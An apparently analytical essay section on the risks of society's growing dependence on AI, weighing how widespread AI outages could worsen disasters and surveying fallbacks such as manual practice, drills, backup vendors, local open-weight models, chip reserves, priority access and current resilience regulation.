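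AI risk surveys call a similar process "enfeeblement". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that each decision to hand a task to AI is reasonable by itself but makes working without AI slightly harder, until society can no longer practically go back. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) applies the idea to companies, where managers may hire fewer junior staff because good output from AI hides the loss of skill.

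These arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements. Nobody has shown that a threshold exists, and the evidence on deskilling is mixed. Rohde also relies on METR's early finding that AI slowed programmers down, which doesn't describe current tools well. Still, the incentives are real, and they should get stronger as AI takes over more expert work, because fewer people will enter a profession with fewer junior jobs.

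For now, the weakest premise is that essential services need AI. Manheim writes that the risk is "likely not yet critical", and power grids and hospitals could keep running without AI today, though less efficiently. But essential services are likely to become more dependent on AI quickly, because companies have good commercial reasons to make them so.

### What could remove AI widely and for long

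No shock so far has made AI unavailable across much of the world for a long time. The attacks in the Gulf had lasting effects, but only in that region, and the database fault in Virginia caused widespread disruption that was soon over. An end to chip production would affect everyone, but AI capacity would probably shrink slowly.

A collapse of the whole American grid would come closest, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Americans would have much more urgent problems than losing AI. People in other countries would still have electricity but would lose much of their AI, so any extra harm from dependence on it would be easiest to see there.

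Governments might also have to switch AI off deliberately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization can have the authority and the physical means to shut down an AI system but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. If a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, or if an enemy had tampered with it, many countries might have to stop using it until its developer understood the problem. The outage could last months, even with every power plant and factory undamaged. Models from other companies would fill much of the gap, unless they had the same flaw.

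Giving AI more expert work does not in itself make it easier to knock out. Higher demand may even spread data centers across more countries, and small models that run on phones and laptops keep improving. The argument requires AI to be lost widely and for a long time, so if dependence continues to grow, this assumption could become its weakest part.

### Whether failures spread and people can repair them

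Companies often don't know that they share a supplier until it fails. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Losses can also grow as they pass through an economy. Jehn and colleagues cite research on Japan in the Second World War, where production fell by about 80% after about 30% of industrial capacity was destroyed. Some of that drop probably came from the Allied blockade, which was also cutting off raw materials.

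Other systems contain their failures well. The attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 cut transatlantic cables in the basement and disabled a nearby exchange that handled 70% of transatlantic internet traffic. According to *Modeling social resilience* (2023), the disruption was minor and global routing returned to normal within hours. Manheim accepts that computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to keep working after losing a part. AI services have only some of this protection, because networks can reroute traffic instantly, but a request to a large model also needs a data center with spare chips.

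Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want separate evidence for each step of a supposed cascade, since a connection between two services does not prove that a failure in one will spread to the other. For AI, there is good evidence that failures spread during short outages, but very little evidence about what happens during long ones.

The premise that recovery needs AI is weak today, because people still do most repairs. Ukrainian crews could run their grid by hand after the 2015 cyberattack, but Jehn and colleagues warn that more modern grids are less likely to have a manual mode. Software deserves the most attention, because if the engineers who maintain data centers come to rely on AI agents, an outage could take away the tool they need to end it, much as most power plants need outside electricity to start. As AI takes over expert work, this premise strengthens more than any of the others,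 because repairing an unfamiliar failure takes expertise.

### How much of the harm would happen anyway

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives a sense of the worst case by predicting crop yields after a global collapse of the electrical grid and the industries that need it. The predictions come from a model of how yields depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, based on a comparison of farmland around the world that allows for climate and soil. In the scenario's first year, farmers ration the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel they have left, and after that they have none.

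| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall once stocks run out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% | 3 points |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | 11 points |
| Corn | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% | 27 points |

These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat. Losses could reach 75% in heavily industrialized farming regions such as Central Europe, while Africa would lose about 26% on average. The true losses could be larger, because the model leaves out modern seeds and an earlier study estimated a 60% fall. But people could eat much of the corn and soybeans that farmers now feed to animals.

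AI is not among the model's inputs, so all of this harm would occur even in a society that had never used AI. The table also gives a rough limit on how much losing AI could add to the harm through these inputs in the first year. If tractors and farm supplies were useless without AI, farmers could not use their remaining stocks, and yields would fall to the lower level a year early. The extra loss would be large for soybeans and corn but small for rice.

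AI dependence could also do damage that the model leaves out. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as a chance to build carts and hand tools, set up communications and learn new crop rotations. Farmers who had always followed an AI system's instructions might waste some of that time. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can erode local knowledge, but they do not measure how much farmers have lost.

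Trade is harder to assess. A summary of research on *food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds that lower yields after an infrastructure collapse would probably disrupt trade less than a sudden loss of sunlight, such as after a nuclear war. But that comparison covers only the effects of smaller harvests, not the difficulty of getting grain to people when ports and trucks have stopped.

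*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which all farming stops but industry is intact. The United States would have large food reserves to live on while it scaled up other ways of making food, and might keep most of its industry running without trade. Working industry gives people many ways to adapt, and a disaster that took away only AI would leave most industry working, at least today.

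Losing AI would therefore matter least in the disasters most likely to disable it for a long time, because the loss of electricity would cause most of the damage anyway. Dependence on AI would probably add the most harm in a medium-sized disaster that disabled AI for weeks or months but left power and industry mostly working.

### From catastrophe to permanent collapse

Even a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not necessarily be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself show an existential outcome, because someone also has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. They express the risk as a product:

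Chance of an existential outcome through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance of avoiding extinction and every other permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and Q is 99%. The chance of a permanent loss is then 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. If dependence on AI doubled the chance of the catastrophe, this risk would double. If it instead lowered Q to 95%, by leaving survivors less able to rebuild, the risk would be five times as high.

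Their rule sets out what an argument has to prove and is not evidence that the risk is small. Grey and Segerie do say in a footnote that a collapse without recovery is extremely unlikely. Moersdorf and colleagues' results fit this view, because the places that use the least fertilizer and machinery would keep most of their harvest. It is much easier to see how losing AI could increase a death toll than how it could permanently prevent recovery.

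The philosopher Toby Ord accounts for such indirect effects with the idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that raises the total existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. He measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks that eliminating war between great powers might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. Dependence on AI could also be a risk factor, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for it. Eliminating that dependence would also mean giving up whatever protection AI provides, so the total risk might go up.

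### When dependence is worth the risk

A simple calculation can compare the protection with the danger. Suppose a disaster does 100 units of harm in a society without AI. If a society depends on AI and the AI keeps working, the harm is 70, because warnings and repairs are better. If the AI fails, the harm is 180. When p is the chance of losing AI in that disaster:

Expected harm = 70 × (1 − p) + 180 × p = 70 + 110p

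This is less than 100 only if p is below 30/110, or about 27%. The threshold depends heavily on the fallback, which determines how much harm the society suffers when AI fails:

| Harm if AI fails | Dependence reduces expected harm if the chance of losing AI is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 13% |
| 180 | 27% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 110 | 75% |
| Less than 100 | Any chance |

The chance of losing AI if the disaster happens, p, cannot be inferred from AI's everyday reliability. If a disaster came once in 50 years and had an even chance of taking AI down for two weeks, AI could still be available about 99.96% of the time on average, but p would be 50%, far above the 27% threshold.

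The chance of losing AI also varies between disasters, so whether dependence increases or reduces total harm can depend almost entirely on one rare event. Suppose nine out of ten disasters have a 5% chance of disabling AI, and the tenth, a long blackout, has a 90% chance. The average is 13.5%, so dependence reduces total harm, even though it makes the blackout much worse. But if the blackout is ten times as harmful as the others in every case, dependence increases total harm by about 25%.

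These calculations leave out the good that AI does between disasters. If AI prevented one unit of harm a year and disasters came 50 years apart, the 27% threshold would rise to 73%. The calculations also treat 180 units of harm as 1.8 times as bad as 100, which may understate the difference if the larger loss would stop a society from recovering.

### The case that AI makes societies safer

Optimists can point out that disasters became less deadly as the world came to depend on electricity and then on computers. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2021 that weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, although the world's population had nearly doubled. It attributed much of the decline to better warnings, which rely on satellites, computers and phones.

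AI is already improving those warnings. In 2024, Google researchers reported that an AI model could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could identify them on the day. The European weather center ECMWF has used an AI forecasting model since 2025 and still runs its conventional model, which gives it a fallback. Warnings are an especially safe use of AI because they do most of their good before the disaster strikes, when people can still leave and the storm hasn't cut off the data center.

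There is less evidence that AI improves repair and planning after a disaster, when it is more likely to be unavailable. Before a disaster, AI could help by finding hidden weaknesses, such as the pigment factory. That would undermine Manheim's argument, which assumes that fragility stays hard to detect and that societies never become rich enough to make backups cheap. Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if either assumption is false, and AI could plausibly make both false.

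Jehn and colleagues found that research on resilience supports both sides of this question. Advanced industry helps a society avoid collapse, partly because the society can convert paper mills and breweries to make food. After a collapse, though, a society with simpler technology would find it easier to adapt. Their review counts a factor even if only one study mentions it, so it can't show which effect is larger.

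The fall in disaster deaths is good evidence that technology can help in floods and storms. It is less clear how much electricity and computers contributed, because countries also built better houses, roads and hospitals as they grew richer. A few extreme events also strongly influence the trend. A single cyclone in what is now Bangladesh killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, around half of that decade's total.

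In nearly all of these disasters, power and communications failed in one region while the rest of the world could send help, so we can learn little from them about a failure everywhere at once. Rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century without a global collapse of the grid. If such a collapse had a 3% chance of happening each year, a century without one would still occur about one time in 20. A risk much above 3% a year is therefore unlikely, but a risk of 1% would fit the record fairly well, and at that rate a collapse would be more likely than not within 70 years. Large AI models have been widely used for only about four years. By the same test, four years without a worldwide loss of AI can't rule out even a 50% risk each year.

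## What would keep essential services running without AI?

Nobody can say how likely a long loss of AI is, so the most useful preparations are those that would help in many different disasters. They can act on any part of the earlier formula for lost service, once it includes p, the chance that a disaster takes AI away:

Expected service lost = p × s × (1 − f) × T

As before, s is AI's share of the work, f is the fraction of it the fallback can replace, and T is the length of the outage. An organization can strengthen its fallback (raising f), make losing AI less likely (lowering p), or shorten the outage (lowering T). Because the terms multiply, halving each of p, (1 − f) and T cuts the expected loss to an eighth, so several cheap measures may do more than one expensive one. Some measures, such as protecting transformers, changing data centers' grid settings or copying data abroad, help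 mainly against particular shocks, while others would help whatever the cause.

### Working without AI on purpose

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. An employer could have everyone do one shift in 20 without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. If people get a quarter less done without AI, this lowers output by 1.25%. If AI improves until they would get 90% less done without it, the same rule lowers output by 4.5%, so managers will be more tempted to drop the rule as dependence grows.

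In medicine, switching off AI so that doctors can practice without it can harm patients. Colonoscopy software raised adenoma detection by about four percentage points at American veterans' hospitals, so switching it off for one examination in 20 would mean missing adenomas in about two more patients per 1,000. Radiologists can avoid this harm by recording their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's. That takes more time, but patients still benefit from the AI and radiologists keep practicing.

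Drills test whether a whole organization can cope without AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that chemical plants prove they can run for 72 hours without it. Each plant would set triggers for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data or a safety alarm, and let the console operator act on them without asking anyone. It would also measure whether staff can stabilize the plant by hand within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, and the people in control would compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

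The essay describes an imagined drill in which a junior operator realizes they have never run the equipment without AI, but it gives no results from a real drill. Chemical plants also have an advantage over hospitals because their emergency systems can shut down a unit within seconds without AI, whereas a hospital can't stop treating its patients.

### Do drills preserve skill or only paperwork?

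Whether essential services could keep running without AI depends mostly on how often people practice working without it. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practice CPR on a dummy every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practiced monthly could perform CPR excellently, compared with 26% of those who practiced every three months and 15% of those who practiced once a year. CPR is a short physical routine, and the skill of reading a scan may fade at a different rate. But the result suggests that an annual drill does little for individual skill. Such a drill can still show that a phone number is out of date or that nobody knows who is in charge, which was the problem in England during the WannaCry cyberattack.

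An organization can bring back a skill it has dropped, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy stopped teaching it in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary, and started again in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks and jamming. It could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If every school had dropped the skill, starting again would have been much harder.

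A sextant gives a position to within a mile or two, compared with a few meters for satellite navigation. That is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbor in fog. Similarly, a fallback for AI could perform much worse than the AI and still prevent most of the harm from losing it. The officers' skill is less certain, because the new lessons initially took only a few hours and there is little public evidence of how well graduates can navigate this way years later. Navy crews also normally use a computer program for the calculations, so part of the fallback needs a working computer.

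### Enough people, and instructions on paper

Practice doesn't help if too few people are left to do the work. Suppose a hospital has 300 urgent scans a day, and a radiologist can read 100 in a shift with AI but only 50 without it. The hospital needs three radiologists on an ordinary day and six when the AI is down. On ordinary days the extra three could do research, teach or work part-time elsewhere, as long as they practice and have agreed to come in when needed. Keeping a minimum number of trained staff is probably the most expensive fallback measure, since wages recur every year, and it is also the hardest to replace quickly.

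Printed procedures cost almost nothing by comparison. A hospital could print in advance the kind of templates that staff at Hillel Yaffe had to create after the ransomware attack. But someone has to replace the printouts when procedures change, and staff have to practice with them. In Ireland, the services that did best were those still using paper records routinely.

None of this helps if staff start from bad information. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* points out that an AI system may give bad results for days before anyone notices, and the people who take over then inherit its errors. An organization therefore needs a record of what the AI changed and a way to reverse those changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes proposals for "undo" functions that group an AI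 agent's actions so that people can reverse them together.

### Vendors that don't fail together

A second AI vendor is a weaker backup if it shares suppliers with the first. Suppose each has problems 5% of the time, and a tenth of those problems come from a component they share. Both then have problems at once about 0.7% of the time, almost three times the 0.25% expected if they shared nothing. Adding a third vendor that uses the same component lowers this only to about 0.5%, so a separate supplier would help more than another vendor.

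The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 took down both Claude and ChatGPT, according to RiskTemplate's *AI Operational Resilience* (2026), so a company that paid for both would have had neither for over three hours. Governments can also cut off several vendors at once. Bain's *Resilience by Design* (2026) warns that export controls and national policy can affect access to advanced AI. A second American vendor would be a poor backup for a country that Washington had cut off.

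To check whether two AI vendors rely on the same components, a customer would need each to disclose its cloud regions, network companies and login systems. The customer would also have to switch between the vendors regularly in normal conditions, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. The second vendor would also need spare capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Vendors therefore have little reason to leave chips idle for customers who might need them in an emergency. Customers would have to pay for reserved capacity, which makes sense for an ambulance service but not for most office work.

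### A model in the building

An open-weight model on a local computer is a more independent backup because it needs no vendor, cloud region or cable. Such models have improved quickly. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Alibaba's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on this broad index of AI ability and came one point behind a DeepSeek model more than 60 times its size. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* still ranked it as one of the two best models with up to 40 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model).

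Whether a model fits on a computer depends mainly on its memory:

Memory needed = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each needs 13.5 gigabytes of memory, or about 15 in practice. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that this compression usually lowers a model's score on the index by one to three points. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the laptop has to read the whole model from memory. The fastest Apple laptop reads 614 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 40 tokens a second, and realistically perhaps 25, which is still faster than anyone reads. But the best scores come from models that reason at length before answering, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost seven minutes at that speed.

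Several studies have measured or estimated how much power such machines need. *GreenBench* (2026) gives a figure of 8–12 watts for a small Apple computer running models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran some of the largest open models, in compressed form, on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that drew 140 watts. The figures below for the high-memory laptop and the server are rough estimates based on typical hardware.

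| Machine | What it can run | Power in use | Energy for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small computer | A 3–9 billion parameter model, one user | About 10 watts | 0.24 kWh |
| High-memory laptop | A 27 billion parameter model, one user | About 100 watts | 2.4 kWh |
| Desktop with 512 GB of memory | A very large compressed model, one user | 140 watts | 3.4 kWh |
| Server with eight AI chips | A very large model, perhaps 100 users at once | 10–15 kilowatts | 240–360 kWh |

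One or two solar panels could power the laptop, though its battery would last only about an hour. Running the server would take 65–100 liters of diesel a day, but only 1–1.5% of the output of a hospital's one-megawatt generator. The laptop costs several thousand dollars, partly because memory is expensive (Ackerman, 2026, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*). The server costs hundreds of thousands.

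How much work these machines could take over is less certain. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 local models on a million questions, about half of them from real chats. The best single model answered 71.4% of the questions successfully. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised this to 88.7%, but in an emergency nobody would know which one to choose. Today's local models are better, but each test question needed only a single reply, which is easier than running a process for hours.

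The gap was wider on harder work. In the system dynamics tests, which involved turning descriptions of a problem into diagrams of causes and effects, large open models on the desktop passed 53–76% of tasks and took two and a half to four minutes on each. Cloud models passed 83–89% and took under a minute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that newer large open models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed ones. A water utility could keep one on a server to help repair its control software, which would reduce build-time dependence.

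A general model can't replace every tool a hospital uses. Software that finds blocked arteries on a brain scan, for example, is a separate product, and the hospital would need the vendor to supply a copy that runs on site. A local chatbot also can't search the web when the network is down, so someone has to store current guidelines with it.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the leading models by 6 to 12 months, and possibly longer in real use. This suggests that essential services could use the newest AI to do better work while keeping enough staff to manage with AI only as capable as last year's.

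### Shortening the outage

If chips or parts are scarce, a reserve could shorten the outage. With world capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, a reserve of new AI chips that makes up 1% of the total today would make up about 0.4% in a year and 0.15% in two. Spare cooling controllers, power supplies and network switches are a better purchase because they are cheaper, they stay useful for longer, and one spare can return many working chips to service. Owners could also store old AI chips instead of scrapping them.

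Much of a chip reserve could be in use until it is needed. Cloud companies already sell discounted capacity on the condition that they can take it back at short notice, and Amazon gives these customers two minutes' warning. A government could pay for the right to take over such capacity in an emergency. This would mean covering the discount and losing some work, but not buying chips to keep in a warehouse. It would help with a shortage but not with a blackout, which could stop the reserve too.

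Whoever controls the remaining compute also needs to know who should get it. Suppose essential services such as hospitals use 5% of an AI vendor's capacity, and the vendor loses 70% of its chips. If the vendor cuts everyone equally, essential services lose 70% of their AI. If it serves them first, they lose none, and everyone else gets 26% of normal instead of 30%. A priority list takes little capacity from other customers as long as it stays short, but every industry will have a reason to be on it.

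Giving essential users priority can work, as it has on telephone networks. The US government gives emergency officials priority on phone calls, and it reported that about 95% of their priority calls got through after the attacks of September 2001, when ordinary lines were jammed. AI has no comparable system. ITU found that satellite links also lack an agreed protocol for allocating scarce capacity after cables break, and that nobody has defined the minimum a population needs.

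Vendors could also agree to take over each other's critical customers. Ukraine's mobile companies did this in March 2022, when they let customers use whichever network still worked. When the Canadian phone company Rogers had a nationwide outage that July, competitors offered to help, but Rogers couldn't move its customers because the systems it needed for the transfer were down too. Canadian companies then signed an agreement to support each other in future outages. To avoid Rogers's problem, AI vendors should keep the login records and customer settings needed for a transfer outside the service that may fail.

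### What the rules already require

Many resilience rules apply to organizations that use AI, but few deal with the possibility that staff can no longer work without it.

| Rules | What they require | What they leave out about AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, for finance | Continuity plans, yearly tests of important systems, incident reports, and exit plans for important suppliers | No specific test of working without AI |
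| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive, for energy, health, water and other sectors | Risk assessments and measures to keep services running | No mention of dependence on AI |
| Britain's regime for critical third parties to finance | Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report incidents | Covers an AI vendor only if the Treasury designates it |
| US guidance for large banks | Plans for disruption, including at suppliers | Guidance rather than new rules, and general in scope |
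| US emergency rules for hospitals | An emergency plan and usually two exercises a year | The exercises don't have to involve losing AI |
| US grid standards | Backup control centers and trained restoration staff | No requirement to practice without AI tools |

The EU's financial law is the strongest of these. It gives European authorities direct oversight of critical technology suppliers, as American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* notes. But the first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 names, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The law for critical entities is still taking effect. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the organizations it covers, which then have ten months to comply.

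Britain's regime began in January 2025. A year later, when a parliamentary committee reviewed the use of AI in finance, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee urged it to do so by the end of 2026.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system or decide not to use it. But this is little help to a hospital that has nobody to read scans without it. Regulators could close much of this gap without new laws by adding loss of AI to the scenarios in tests that banks, hospitals and utilities already have to run.

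### Proposals for stronger rules

The report by ITU, the UN disaster agency and Sciences Po, a French university, goes furthest in calling for a human fallback. Its six priorities are to study how digital failures spread, make accidental failures a core part of risk planning, strengthen international standards, coordinate on the most urgent risks, build society's ability to cope, and build trust between the organizations involved. The standards would include a fallback that works without digital systems, and building the ability to cope would include keeping up the skills to use it. In one of the report's scenarios, a health authority loses its data on available hospital beds during a heatwave because the system had moved to the cloud 18 months earlier and nobody had consulted the authority. Mapping dependencies could catch such a mistake cheaply. The recommendations are broad and set no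 budget, deadline or minimum level of service.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), by the Washington think tank American Security Project, focuses on keeping AI running and makes no recommendations about people working without it. It proposes making AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, which would give one federal agency responsibility for them. The agencies responsible for water, energy and communications would have to map how data centers depend on those sectors and hold joint exercises. The report also supports a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act, an emergency industrial law, to AI infrastructure projects.

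The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps would take at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing by 2030, and $2 billion for physical and cyber defenses. The spending on defenses looks like much better value for resilience, because extra data centers provide a backup only if someone keeps part of their capacity free. Demand for AI would probably fill them as soon as they opened.

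Casper and Mindermann treat societal resilience as one of four main areas of AI safety research. Most of their five goals for it concern harm that AI causes, such as cyberattacks and scams. One goal is to improve institutions' ability to recover from disruptions, but they don't say how. Hardly anyone has measured how long different professions can work without AI, and research on that would fit under this goal.

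### Which measures would last

Idle capacity is easy to cut from a budget. In 2006, California began buying mobile hospitals and thousands of ventilators for a future pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying to maintain them, which saved less than $6 million a year. It no longer had them when COVID-19 arrived. An idle warehouse of AI chips would be even harder to justify, since the chips lose value every month and companies would be eager to rent them.

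Competition also discourages companies from keeping a fallback. A company with a 5% profit margin that spends 2% of its revenue on one gives up two-fifths of its profit, while a rival that spends nothing can cut its prices. Expensive measures such as minimum staffing will therefore probably last only if regulators require them of every competitor, or if governments pay for them. The best time to set such a requirement is before the staff leave. Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* discusses the same timing problem for public services in places such as Iraq's Kurdistan Region, which was hit by 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026 while it was moving services online.

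Backups can also share the weakness they are meant to guard against, as the two vendors behind Cloudflare did. AI may make this more common. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, argues in *The Use of AI* (2026) that designing resilient computer systems is becoming too complex for people, so AI will have to help. This could well prevent many outages, but if engineers can't restore a system without AI, they need a local model or a simpler backup system that they understand.

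Measures are most likely to last if people use them on ordinary days. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer stays in practice and catches some of the AI's mistakes. A local model that handles routine or confidential work stays up to date, and staff know how to use it. Computing capacity reserved for emergencies can be sold at a discount until it is needed. Priority lists and printed procedures earn nothing, but they are cheap enough to survive most budget cuts if someone has the job of keeping them current.
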